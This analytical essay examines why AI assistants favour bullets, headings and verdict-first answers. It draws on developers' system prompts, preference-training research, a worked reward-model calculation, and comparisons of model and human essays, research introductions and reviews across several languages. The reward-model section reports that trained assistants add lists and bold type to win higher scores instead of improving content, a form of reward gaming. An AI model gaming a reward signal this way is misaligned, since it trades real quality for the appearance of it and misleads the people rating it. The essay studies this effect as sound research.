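The prompts for Claude Opus 4.5, dated November 2025 and January 2026, nearly banned lists. In *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), Anthropic told Claude to write reports, documents, technical documentation and explanations in paragraphs, without bullets or numbered lists unless the person asked for them, and to write any list as part of a sentence. Elsewhere, Claude could use bullets if they were "essential" to express the information clearly, and each bullet should normally be at least one or two sentences long.

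This rule can't have come from technical writing, because technical writers use numbered steps all the time. It is closer to the conventions of essays and magazine articles. It may also have been meant more to correct a habit than to set an ideal. The formatting section begins with an instruction to avoid over-formatting, which Claude wouldn't need if it seldom over-formatted.

By September 2026 the rule had loosened. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lets Claude use lists when someone asks for them or when the content has enough parts that they "help with clarity". It no longer bans lists in reports and explanations, although Claude should still use only as much formatting as clarity requires. Anthropic may have changed its mind about reports, or the newer model may have needed less restraint because it was less prone to making lists.

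In its prompt, Anthropic rules out all formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats because it "lends a more formal and professional tone" that might feel at odds with such a conversation. Anthropic therefore regards headings and bullets as marks of professional writing, which is better evidence that these conventions come from the office than an outsider's guess. If bullets turn a conversation with someone in distress into a consultation, then layout doesn't merely package an answer but affects what the reply does, as genre scholars would expect. However, Anthropic doesn't show that readers everywhere see formatting this way, and a friend's list of who is bringing what to a picnic is an easy counterexample.

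In May 2026 OpenAI moved in the other direction, updating GPT-5.5 Instant, a model in ChatGPT, to give fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". The other company relaxed its near-ban on bullets the same year, so both may be heading for moderate use. Neither has a settled template for layout.

Instructions about the order of an answer look more consistent. An OpenAI update in February 2026 made GPT-5.2 Instant more reliable at putting the most important information first when users asked for advice or instructions. Anthropic's September prompt tells Claude to identify and say what matters most for the audience and context, and to let people find the main part quickly. It also tells Claude to try to address an ambiguous question before asking for clarification, so the questions a doctor would begin with come second. Even without bullets, an answer that follows these rules would resemble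 a briefing note. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so their agreement is weak evidence about the instructions of Google, Meta or Chinese developers.

The verdict-first order has at least one large exception. On legal and financial questions, Anthropic wants Claude to provide the facts a person needs to decide, without a confident recommendation, and to mention that it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. A user who asks whether to sell some shares should therefore get the supporting material of a briefing note, but not the recommendation that would open it. This practice probably comes from the caution of licensed professions, or of companies that worry about liability, but Anthropic gives no reason in the prompt.

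### Who can change the default

Both companies let users override most of these rules. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority, and most of the style rules were "guidelines", the lowest rank. Users can override a guideline without mentioning it, because OpenAI lets the assistant infer their preferences from context, background knowledge and their history. The commentator Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the instructions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that guidelines remain weak defaults. Anthropic tells Claude always to comply when someone asks for no bullets, headings or bold type, and its apps let users save preferences about tone and formatting.

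This makes it hard to argue that either company imposes one form on everyone, but people whose conventions differ from the default have to ask for something else. A user can easily ask for fewer bullets. It is harder to ask for an answer that builds up to its point, or that omits what a polite writer would leave unsaid, because the user has to know that the assistant's default is one convention among several and be able to describe another.

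The Spec restricts guessing at a user's preferences. In one example, a user on video, wearing traditional clothing, asks for dinner recipes. The assistant should ask which cuisines or ingredients the user prefers. OpenAI calls it "presumptuous and potentially offensive" to suggest recipes from the culture that the clothes seem to indicate. The same objection would apply to choosing the order of an answer based on a user's name or appearance.

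The October 2025 version of OpenAI's instructions lets a user's language affect what the assistant leaves out. In one example, a user who has mentioned being in the United States asks about the phrases "Black lives matter" and "all lives matter", and the assistant agrees with both but adds how people have used them politically. In another, a user asks in Korean whether all lives matter, and the assistant simply agrees, on the assumption that the American dispute may not be relevant. That assumption is reasonable for most people who write in Korean, but it would probably be wrong for a Korean speaker in Los Angeles.

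The rules for accents are meant to separate cultural form from content. The assistant should not put on a Nepalese accent because someone asks about Mount Everest. If the user requests the accent, only the sound should change, and a reply that also adds "my friend" and references to brave sherpas violates the rules. This separation works because the same sentence can be spoken in many accents. It is harder to reorder an argument without changing its content, as the two versions of the river-path passage showed.

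According to Newsroom America, the October 2026 revision adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want, and a default on following relevant social norms. An assistant with a long record of someone's own writing could, in principle, learn that person's conventions without guessing from nationality. For a stranger's first message, it would still have to decide whose norms are relevant.

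OpenAI counted sections on loving humanity and being curious among the style guidance it cut back. Mowshowitz objects that they are too important to count as style. Like the disagreement among genre scholars, this one is about where the form of an answer ends and its substance begins.

### From instruction to behaviour

A model's behavior may differ from its developer's published rules. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its released models did "not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and that the public version might leave out some details. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it.

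The instructions can also suggest conflicting formats. Anthropic tells Claude never to use bullet points when declining a request, because the extra care of writing sentences helps to "soften the blow". Yet the same prompt contains a sample reply in which Claude declines to draw the cover of the picture book *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, then offers two alternatives in a numbered list. The sample technically follows the rule, which mentions only bullet points, but a model that learns from both could reasonably use either prose or a list in a refusal.

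The developers say even less about why they chose one convention over another. Their stated reasons concern predictability, reading time, cost and tone, and they don't mention copying any profession's habits. User feedback may be another influence. When OpenAI changed the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it wrote in the release notes that the update "directly reflects user feedback". Developers may therefore keep or drop a rule that began as an office habit because of how users respond to the results.

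## How training turns annotators' preferences into one format

A model can learn a formatting habit, such as the one Anthropic tries to restrain in Claude through prompts, from the text it is first trained to predict or from the ratings that people and machines later give its answers.

### Markdown in the training text

GitHub, where programmers share code, and Stack Overflow, where they answer each other's questions, are two large sites that use Markdown. An answer on Stack Overflow is often a block of code with a few sentences of explanation, which is also how assistants usually answer programming questions. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) points out that the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training models, draws heavily on both sites. But there is no public estimate of how much training text is in Markdown.

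Markdown files use dashes to mark list items and divide sections. Freeburg, an independent researcher, proposes that models trained on these files learn a general tendency to mark boundaries, and that this tendency continues when a user asks for plain prose, in the form of the em dash, the long dash that many readers now take as a sign of machine writing.

Freeburg had twelve models from five companies write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, once with no instruction about format and once with a one-sentence instruction to use flowing prose and no Markdown. The instruction removed all headings, bullets, numbered lists and bold type from eleven models and nearly all from the twelfth, so this formatting is not deeply fixed, at least in essays. Em dashes persisted in some models. GPT-4.1 went from 10.6 per 1,000 words to 9.1, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.1 to 0.2, and two Llama models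 from Meta used none either way. Eight published essays by people ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a machine wrote something.

The most useful part of the study compares one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The base model produced 28 Markdown features in ten essays, and the finished assistant produced five. In this model, then, the formatting came from the text the base model was trained on, and Meta's later training reduced it. The usual account is the opposite, that human judges teach a model to make lists. The numbers are small, though, and the finished assistant used about 0.5 features per 1,000 words in this comparison but 1.9 in the twelve-model test, which was meant to use the same model and task.

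Freeburg's explanation of the dashes remains a proposal. Freeburg argues that later training amplified a habit from Markdown in models that use many dashes and suppressed it in models that use none, but concedes that this makes the theory hard to test. A proper test would need a model trained on text with little Markdown, such as books. The blogger Sean Goedecke has suggested that the dashes come instead from nineteenth-century books in the training text, which use them often. The study also covers only essays, which people seldom write in bullets, so it can't show how the same models format answers to practical questions, such as how to unblock a sink, where bullets are more common.

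### What judges choose

In preference training, developers use judges' choices to build a reward model that scores new answers, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. If the judges like lists, for whatever reason, the reward model can learn to score lists higher.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked for such preferences in human voters and in GPT-4, then a common machine judge. The human votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two anonymous answers. In about 50,000 votes, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, and the winners also contained more bold type and lists. GPT-4 favoured the same features, usually more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not. The human result is only a correlation, because an answer with a list may also be more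 complete.

The researchers tested machine judges more strictly. For each feature, they took 200 answers that had it, removed only that feature, and had each judge compare the two versions. A judge indifferent to format would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time and the list version 76% of the time. Reward models' preferences varied widely. One chose lists 93.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and one chose bold type only 37.5% of the time. A year later, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reported that the reward models and AI judges in its tests chose structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time.

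A reward model can learn to prefer lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on comparisons from which they had removed lists, and it chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the list version always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or about one comparison in 700, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold type raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%. A few annotators who consistently prefer lists could therefore be enough to give a reward model that preference, if nothing else in the data counteracted it.

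The preference then passed to the assistant. Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold type and lists, and it used more after training with any of the reward models, including the one trained on cleaned data. The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring the assistant's newest answers during training. The researchers' explanation is that adding a list is easier than improving the content, so a model trained for a higher score learns to add lists first.

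The criteria judges use may matter as much as who the judges are. Format biases were weaker in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format influences judges less when they rate specific qualities like these than when they choose the better answer overall.

Some researchers reward formatting deliberately. *MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's "Markdown Awareness" on 20,000 tasks in English and Chinese. GPT-4o rewrites each answer in more structured Markdown, and the original scores highest if its formatting already matches the rewrite. A clear answer in plain paragraphs loses points whenever GPT-4o would have added headings. The scores agreed with human choices 84% of the time, but the researchers had picked tasks they thought deserved a well-formatted answer.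 They also trained weaker models on the dataset until the models formatted about as well as GPT-4o. Such training can spread one company's house style to other companies' models, in both languages, without any new judge asking for it.

Nearly all this evidence concerns features that a program can count, such as asterisks and words. These experiments don't test whether judges also favour answers that give the verdict before the reasons.

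### How a small majority becomes a habit

Even modest preferences can produce a nearly uniform format, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that 70% of judges like lists and choose the list version of an answer 70% of the time. The other 30% like prose and choose the prose version 70% of the time, which means that they choose the list 30% of the time. Across all judges, the share of choices that go to the list is

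0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. The difference between two answers' scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. Here the odds are 0.58 to 0.42 for the list version, so it scores higher by ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32.

The developer now trains the assistant to earn high scores, but subtracts a penalty when its answers drift away from those of the model it started as. The penalty keeps it from producing nonsense that happens to score well. Its size is β (beta) multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. A small β makes moving cheap. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best trade-off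 between score and penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the answer's score, exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to one. If the model starts by using lists and prose equally often, the starting probabilities cancel, and the odds of a list are exp(0.32/β), or 0.58/0.42 raised to the power 1/β.

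| β | Odds of a list against prose | Share of answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.01 | about 100 trillion to 1 | almost 100% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They prove that training in this range gives the majority's choice far more weight than its share of the population. If judges choose one answer 80% of the time and β is 0.1, the trained model produces that answer 99.9999% of the time.

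The training text still matters, because the formula multiplies by the starting probability. With the same judges and β at 0.1, a model that began with lists in 4% of its answers would end up with them in about half. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the extreme case, in which the starting model almost always gives one of two answers. Training can then eliminate the other answer regardless of what the judges prefer, as happened in experiments with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. If the starting model rarely produces a form, judges who like it may never see an example to choose.

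Setting β at 1 would make the output match the judges' choices, with 58% lists and 42% prose. But the assistant would choose between them at random, so someone who likes prose would still get a list more than half the time. In this imaginary crowd, 68% of answers match the reader's usual preference when the assistant uses lists 96% of the time, but only 53% match when it uses them 58% of the time. Random variety would therefore serve readers worse on average than a single format, though it would spread the mismatches more evenly between the two groups. To do better for both groups, the assistant would need some sign of which one the reader belonged to.

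Slocum and colleagues propose a training method that controls variety separately from closeness to the starting model. It gave more varied answers with less loss of quality than the usual approach of making the model choose each word more randomly. Quality still fell when they pushed the model close to proportional shares. They suspect that some disagreement between raters is error, in which case following the majority helps. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data they trained on, and earlier researchers attributed much of this to noise. The 42% of choices that went to prose in the example might come from careless clicking or from people who learned to write differently, and the pooled figure would be the same in either case.

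The calculation assumes that format is the only difference between two answers and that the same preference applies to every request. It also assumes that the reward model learns the judges' choices exactly and that training runs until it reaches the best trade-off. A real reward model takes the request into account, so it can learn that judges want a list for camping equipment and prose for a condolence letter. But if two people send the same question and want different forms, a model trained on pooled choices can't tell them apart. Developers also train on example answers, reward things like code that runs, and write instructions about format afterwards. So 96% is not a forecast for any actual assistant, and the wide differences in layout between current models show that developers can steer the result.

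### Correcting for style

When Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the bias by deleting every pair containing lists or bold type, they lost 57% of their data and the reward model became worse at judging answers. Training the reward model to score quality and format separately, then ignoring the format score, worked better. The model chose lists 54% of the time, down from 92.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) contaminated its data in the same way and also brought the rates close to 50%.

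More recent methods correct a reward model after it has been trained. *SteerRM* (2026) compares the scores a reward model gives the same text with and without Markdown, finds the internal signals that respond to the formatting, and suppresses them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five stylistic features, including length, the number of paragraphs, bold type and exclamation marks.

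Correcting a preference for long answers can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models whose developers had selected the training data to remove that preference, and some of the models preferred short wrong answers to correct ones.

Most of these methods aim to give the formatted and plain versions of an answer the same score. This treats format as irrelevant to quality, which is wrong for a reader who follows numbered steps more easily. Equal scores also don't make the assistant neutral, because the formula then leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, and the choice between lists and prose still depends on the training text and the example answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test with a better target. It uses votes in which the voter chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model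 passes if it scores the voter's choice higher. The test covers only single questions in English, without code.

A model can also rise in public rankings by writing longer answers. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry formula for differences between competing answers in length, headings, bold type and lists, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The formula could then attribute part of a win to style and the rest to the model. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. They point out that a long answer may win because it explains more, and a correction based on past votes can't fully separate that from a preference for length.

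The site's operators later added emojis and emotional tone to the features they correct for. But in August 2025 they stopped applying the correction by default to the web search ranking because, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Genre scholars would expect this difference, since people use text differently when they look up a fact than when they chat.

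The votes also reach developers. When Arena, as the site is now called, tests an unreleased model, it gives the developer conversation data to help improve the model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Since July 2026 it has also ranked new models with reward models built from millions of users' votes. Meta has already trained a model to please voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site said that the company had entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer.

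### Who the judges are

The people who vote on public websites are easier to describe than the annotators developers pay. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers users of the company's chat application, who compare answers during their normal conversations. About 32% were in Asia, 25% in North America, 20% in Europe and 9% in Africa. Their median age was 31, and 89% had a college degree. They wrote 65% of their prompts in English. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that slightly more than half of recent votes on Chatbot Arena were on conversations in English, with the rest in over 100 other languages.

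Scale AI's users preferred long, formatted answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Models that often answered in plain text instead of Markdown tended to rank lower. This preference is therefore not confined to Americans or to programmers, since coding made up only 12% of the prompts. But nearly all these users were graduates, and the report doesn't break the preference down by country or education.

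The best-known description of paid annotators is old and covers few people. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI reported hiring about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and almost nine in ten had a degree. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's. In its guidelines, OpenAI instructed them to favour clear language, to mark down long or rambling answers, and not to assume that "football" meant the American game. A later preference for long answers would therefore have gone against that project's written instructions.

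Freeburg describes annotators as disproportionately technical people who are comfortable with structured writing, and uses this to explain why training favours Markdown. The 2022 survey suggests that annotators are well educated, but Freeburg cites no evidence that they are technical.

Where annotators went to school could affect which responses they choose if they prefer familiar text to unusual text, a tendency that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as "typicality bias". A graduate from Manila and one from Chicago may find different kinds of writing familiar, though they may also have learned much the same essay form.

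The argument about African annotators began in April 2024, when the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that ChatGPT uses "delve" so often because the word is common in Nigerian business English and AI companies outsource much of their annotation to Africa. *Time* had reported in January 2023 that OpenAI used workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, to label violent and hateful text for a safety filter. But neither article shows that Kenyans or Nigerians wrote or ranked answers to train ChatGPT, which is a different job from labelling text for a filter, so the link to its style is a guess.

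The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' offered a different explanation in a 2025 essay, after readers had mistaken his prose for a machine's. He argued that Kenyan schools drilled pupils in a formal, carefully structured English that came from British rule, and that the models had learned from a great deal of similar formal writing. If he is right, Kenyan prose and ChatGPT's could resemble each other even if no Kenyan had ever rated an answer.

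Both explanations are mainly about vocabulary and tone, and a preference for "delve" is weak evidence of a preference for bullet points. A developer could test the effect on format directly by having annotators in Lagos and Chicago judge the same pairs of answers, training a reward model on each group's choices, and comparing the resulting assistants. Both groups would need identical guidelines, since the UltraFeedback results suggest that the questions judges are asked can also change how much format affects their judgments.

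## How model-written explanations, essays and code compare with human ones

Training could push assistants towards one format, but we can only tell whether it has by examining what they write. The fairest test is to compare a model's text with a human text of the same genre, written with the same information and for the same readers. Otherwise, a difference in form may only reflect a difference in purpose. The most detailed comparisons of model and human writing cover opinion essays and research articles.

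### Opinion essays

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model-written essays on public questions, such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The human essays were 1,039 that the *New York Times* had invited for 195 online debates, typically about 350 words long, and 448 from 61 *Boston Review* forums, typically about 1,150 words long. Five models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. In some runs, a model received only the question. In others, it was asked to write a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, or to write as one of the human contributors, given that person's main argument, tone and a short biography.

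The researchers had a model label every paragraph by its function, such as thesis, support, concession or proposal. Essays that models wrote from the question alone were more likely than human ones to open with a thesis, follow it with support and end with a proposal. After a supporting paragraph, the *Times* contributors wrote another one 50.5% of the time and a proposal 12.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% and 29.4% for the models. In the *Boston Review* forums, where writers had three times as much space, the models also turned to proposals more than twice as often as people did (17.7% against 7.2%).

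Asking models for variety changed what they argued much more than how they structured the argument. In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments had no close match among the others in the same debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When models were asked for varied essays, their figure rose to between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini). The same request told them to vary the flow of the argument, but the structure stayed nearly the same. Models still devoted 89.7% of their paragraphs to arguing, compared with 71.5% for people, who used more of their space to explain and sometimes told a story. The models' share was similar, at 89.1%, when they were given a real contributor's argument and tone.

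In the cleanliness debate, all five models argued that Americans should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Another wrote about religious purification rites as a search for the sacred, and another about the futility of trying to control life in the suburbs. Neither of those essays seems to lead to a proposal. A writer who expects to finish with a recommendation may pass over such ideas. Bawarshi and other genre scholars attribute this kind of effect to form. Kim and colleagues measured the structure and the arguments separately, so their results don't establish that one causes the other.

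The human essays are an unusual sample. Editors commissioning a debate have a reason to choose people who disagree, so the nine contributors probably differed more than nine people picked at random would. They also wrote for two American publications with well-educated readers. This complicates the complaint that assistants write like Americans, because the human essays are largely American public writing and the models' essays differ from them. An essay that states a thesis, supports it briefly and moves to a proposal looks more like a policy memo or a school exercise than like the contributors' essays.

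Automatic judges may reinforce the difference. Kim and colleagues gave six evaluators 550 pairs of essays, each with one essay by a person and one by a model making the same main argument. Five evaluators favoured the model's essay in 89% to 100% of the debates, while the sixth, a reward model for creative writing, showed no clear preference. But the evaluators compared whole essays, so their preferences may reflect polish rather than structure.

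### Research introductions

A second comparison controls better for what the writer knows. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* compares the introductions of 76 published applied linguistics articles with new ones written by four models. Each model received the article's title and content, the abstracts of the works cited in the original introduction, and a target length. Each model wrote one introduction per article for each of two prompts, for a total of 608. ChatGPT then labelled both sets of introductions using the moves of Swales's CARS model and the smaller steps within them. Measured against expert labels, ChatGPT was 92% as accurate as trained human annotators.

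Human authors opened 46% of their introductions by claiming that the topic was important and 32% by going straight to earlier research. The models opened with earlier research in at most 12% of their introductions, and none of the 608 began by announcing the present study, as a few human introductions did. At least one of the three moves was missing from 28% of the human introductions, while the models nearly always included all three.

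In Adika's Ghanaian study, 17 of 59 introductions (29%) never pointed to a gap in earlier work, which is CARS's second move. The same move was missing from 19 of the 76 applied linguistics articles (25%), which come from journals at every level of prestige. Different annotators produced the two counts, so the comparison is rough, but the similar rates suggest that the omission is not peculiar to Ghana. Where an original had no second move, stated no explicit gap or made no claim of importance, between 86% and 96% of the machine-written versions added the missing element. A linguist who asks an assistant for an introduction will therefore probably get one that points to a gap in the research, whether or not the journal's readers expect it.

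The second prompt gave the models the definitions of the moves and steps. It also told them that moves could recur and appear in any order. The models' introductions became more alike, as the number of different move sequences in each set of 76 shows:

| Writer | Plain prompt | Prompt with CARS definitions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 18 | 9 |
| Claude | 24 | 11 |
| Gemma | 14 | 8 |
| Qwen | 35 | 25 |

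The human authors used 36. With the plain prompt, Qwen used almost as many, so its variety was similar, but it returned to an earlier move in 95% of its introductions, compared with 66% of the human ones.

The researchers suspect that models follow the order in which the prompt lists the moves. Knowing the theory did not have this effect on people. Some of the 76 articles are themselves about Swales's model or this kind of analysis, and the four that an expert read closely had no structure in common. An assistant can apparently treat a description of a genre as instructions to follow. Describing the parts of an introduction from another tradition might therefore produce a stiff version of it. Providing examples may work better, although the study did not test that.

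A reader could also notice the uniformity. A student who had a guide to the moves and a summary of the models' habits judged 120 introductions, half of them by Claude, and identified 90% correctly. The student recognised all 30 that Claude wrote with the definitions and 24 of the 30 it wrote without them.

### Answers, encyclopaedia entries and reviews

Everyday explanations written by models can be compared with people's forum answers to the same questions. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and one of Alibaba's Qwen models answer 588 questions in Chinese from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Native speakers who work with language models then saw a human and a model answer side by side, and on average identified the human one at least 98% of the time.

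The human answers ranged from very short to very long, and some long ones had no proper paragraphs. People described their own experiences, gave blunt opinions and often didn't address the question directly. The models gave general advice in tidy paragraphs or lists with bold subtitles. Part of the contrast comes from the writers' purpose. Wang and colleagues found that Zhihu users cared more about expressing themselves than about helping the person who asked. In Miller's terms, a forum post and an assistant's reply respond to different situations, even when they answer the same question. A teacher's reply to a pupil would be a fairer comparison for the assistant's.

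GPT-4o wrote 600 introductions to Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, and a native speaker could tell them from the real ones only 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing. The same model's summaries of Vietnamese news were recognisable 80.3% of the time. Wikipedia's editors have already made its entries fairly uniform, and models train on them heavily, so a model has less variation to remove. In Kazakh, annotators identified the human Wikipedia text more often, 79.7% of the time, partly because the model kept ending sentences with the same formal phrase, *bolyp tabylady*.

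Another comparison looked at English meta-reviews, in which a senior referee sums up the other referees' reports on a conference paper. The human ones had no fixed structure and were usually short. GPT-4o and Claude wrote longer ones, with headings such as "Strengths" and "Weaknesses", bullet points and an explicit decision. The prompt had asked for a final decision, so its inclusion is weak evidence of the models' defaults. When the annotators revised the prompt to discourage formulaic writing, about half of the new reviews switched from lists to paragraphs. They still followed the same sequence of a summary, praise for the paper's novelty, the referees' concerns and a recommendation to accept. As with the opinion essays, new instructions changed the surface of the text more easily than the order of its parts.

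### German, Korean and Japanese

Studies in other languages can show whether assistants adopt local genres or use the same form across languages, but the evidence is mixed and some of it is slight. *ChatGPT and Its Text Genre Competence* examines 40 German conversations, covering six genres, with ChatGPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced. ChatGPT wrote job advertisements well, putting sections and bullet points where German readers expect them. Its birthday messages and letters of condolence were formulaic. One birthday message praised the recipient's "positive nature" and "warm heart". But the model had no information about the recipient, and a person writing to a stranger might be just as formulaic.

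The German school essay called the *Erörterung* is a better test, because it has conventions that a model could have learned. Pupils discuss a disputed question, either building from the weakest argument to the strongest or alternating arguments for and against. ChatGPT always listed its arguments one after another, without setting them against each other or weighing them. The researchers suggest that the genre may have been too rare in the training text. The finding rests on a few essays from one conversation, so it is not clear evidence that the model replaced a local form with a general one.

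Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores that three university students of Korean language and literature had given to 24 argumentative essays by four models and six by school pupils. The models averaged 71.79 points out of 100 and the pupils 53.44. Correct spelling and a suitable level of formality accounted for 44.7% of the 18.35-point gap. Every model essay got full marks for spelling from all three raters, and nearly every one did for formality. The pupils scored higher than every model for natural Korean phrasing and for creative content, though the raters agreed poorly on both.

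So the models followed the explicit rules of Korean school writing and did worse where there was no rule to follow. But the size of the gap between models and pupils depends on the marking scheme. The raters had helped design the scheme for the study, after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models. It gives half of its points to expression, while the National Institute of Korean Language framework it borrows from gives expression 10 points out of 45. The models still scored higher than the pupils when Park and Han tried other weightings. The study used only two pupils' essays from each level of school, too few to show how Korean pupils in general compare with models.

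In Japanese, the difficulty was the level of politeness. Written Japanese normally uses either a polite style, with verbs ending in *desu* or *masu*, or a plain style, and news reports use the plain one. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the headlines of 300 articles from the BBC's Japanese service and asked for matching news reports, it often wrote them in the polite style. English has no equivalent choice of verb endings, so the mistake can't have been carried over directly from English. It looks more like the voice of a Japanese shop assistant or help line. The prompts were polite requests in Japanese, which may have encouraged this.

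Explicitly telling the model to use the plain style did little to make its articles harder to distinguish from human ones. Annotators recognised the human article 86.4% of the time without the instruction and 86% with it. However, the first figure is 62% elsewhere in the paper, so it isn't clear how recognisable the texts were originally. A British broadcaster's Japanese service is also an imperfect substitute for Japanese newspapers, and some of its articles may be translations.

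The same study's comparisons in other languages are similarly hard to interpret. In Chinese, models tended to begin the paragraphs of school essays with words for "first", "moreover" and "finally", while pupils' essays were more varied. But the topics of most of the pupils' essays were unknown, so the models wrote on other topics, and some of the difference may come from comparing arguments with stories. In Arabic, articles from the Egyptian newspaper *Youm7* appeared as single blocks of text, while GPT-4o divided its versions into short sections. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the articles from the web may have stripped out their paragraph breaks, so this difference may not reflect the newspaper's conventions.

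### Looking for an English accent

If English shapes what models write in other languages, their French or Chinese should differ measurably from native writing. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, using 3,722 topics with Wikipedia entries in English, French and Chinese. They had six small models describe each topic in all three languages and compared the results with the Wikipedia entries, which people had written in each language rather than translated.

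Their first measure concerns vocabulary. Let P be the share of human text that each word makes up, Q the same for model text, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero if people and model use every word equally often.

The second measure concerns sentence structure. A program draws each sentence as a tree that links every word to the word it depends on, and scores two sentences as similar if their trees share many branches. The researchers then calculated

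average similarity among human sentences + average similarity among model sentences − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

This measure is zero if the model's sentences resemble human ones as much as human ones resemble each other. The baseline compares one set of human texts with another. The table gives the results as percentages, with the lowest and highest figures among the six models.

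| Language | Vocabulary, human baseline | Vocabulary, models | Sentence structure, human baseline | Sentence structure, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.1 | 23.3–30.4 | 3.5 | 13.6–22.2 |
| French | 24.3 | 28.7–38.4 | 3.2 | 11.3–24.2 |
| Chinese | 25.9 | 33.3–41.0 | 2.9 | 10.3–23.3 |

The models' vocabulary was further from that of native writers in French and Chinese than in English, but their sentence structure didn't follow this pattern. Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, came closer to native sentence structure in Chinese (10.3) and French (11.3) than in English (16.8), although only 8% of its training text was in languages other than English. Models also weren't reliably closer to native writing in the language of their developer's home country. Both Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba were further from native Chinese vocabulary than Llama 3.1 was.

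A distance also doesn't show which way a model's writing has moved. A model whose Chinese is unlike that of Chinese Wikipedia editors might have moved towards English, towards translated Chinese or towards a style that no group of people uses. Evidence of English influence would have to show the text moving towards something that English writers do. Wang and colleagues report a small example from Italian crime news. Italian uses the passive more than English does, and the models rarely used it, though this was one annotator's impression after about 100 articles.

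These studies examine words and sentences, not how a text is organized. A text could be faultless French by both measures and still put its conclusion where an American manager would want it. It could also be organized in a typically French way despite its odd vocabulary.

### Where models differ from one another

AI assistants' answers can be told apart, which suggests that the assistants have not all absorbed the same convention in the same way. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to identify which of five 2024 models had written an answer: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. With the full text, the program was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. When they replaced every word with a meaningless marker and kept only the Markdown, it was still right 73.1% of the time.

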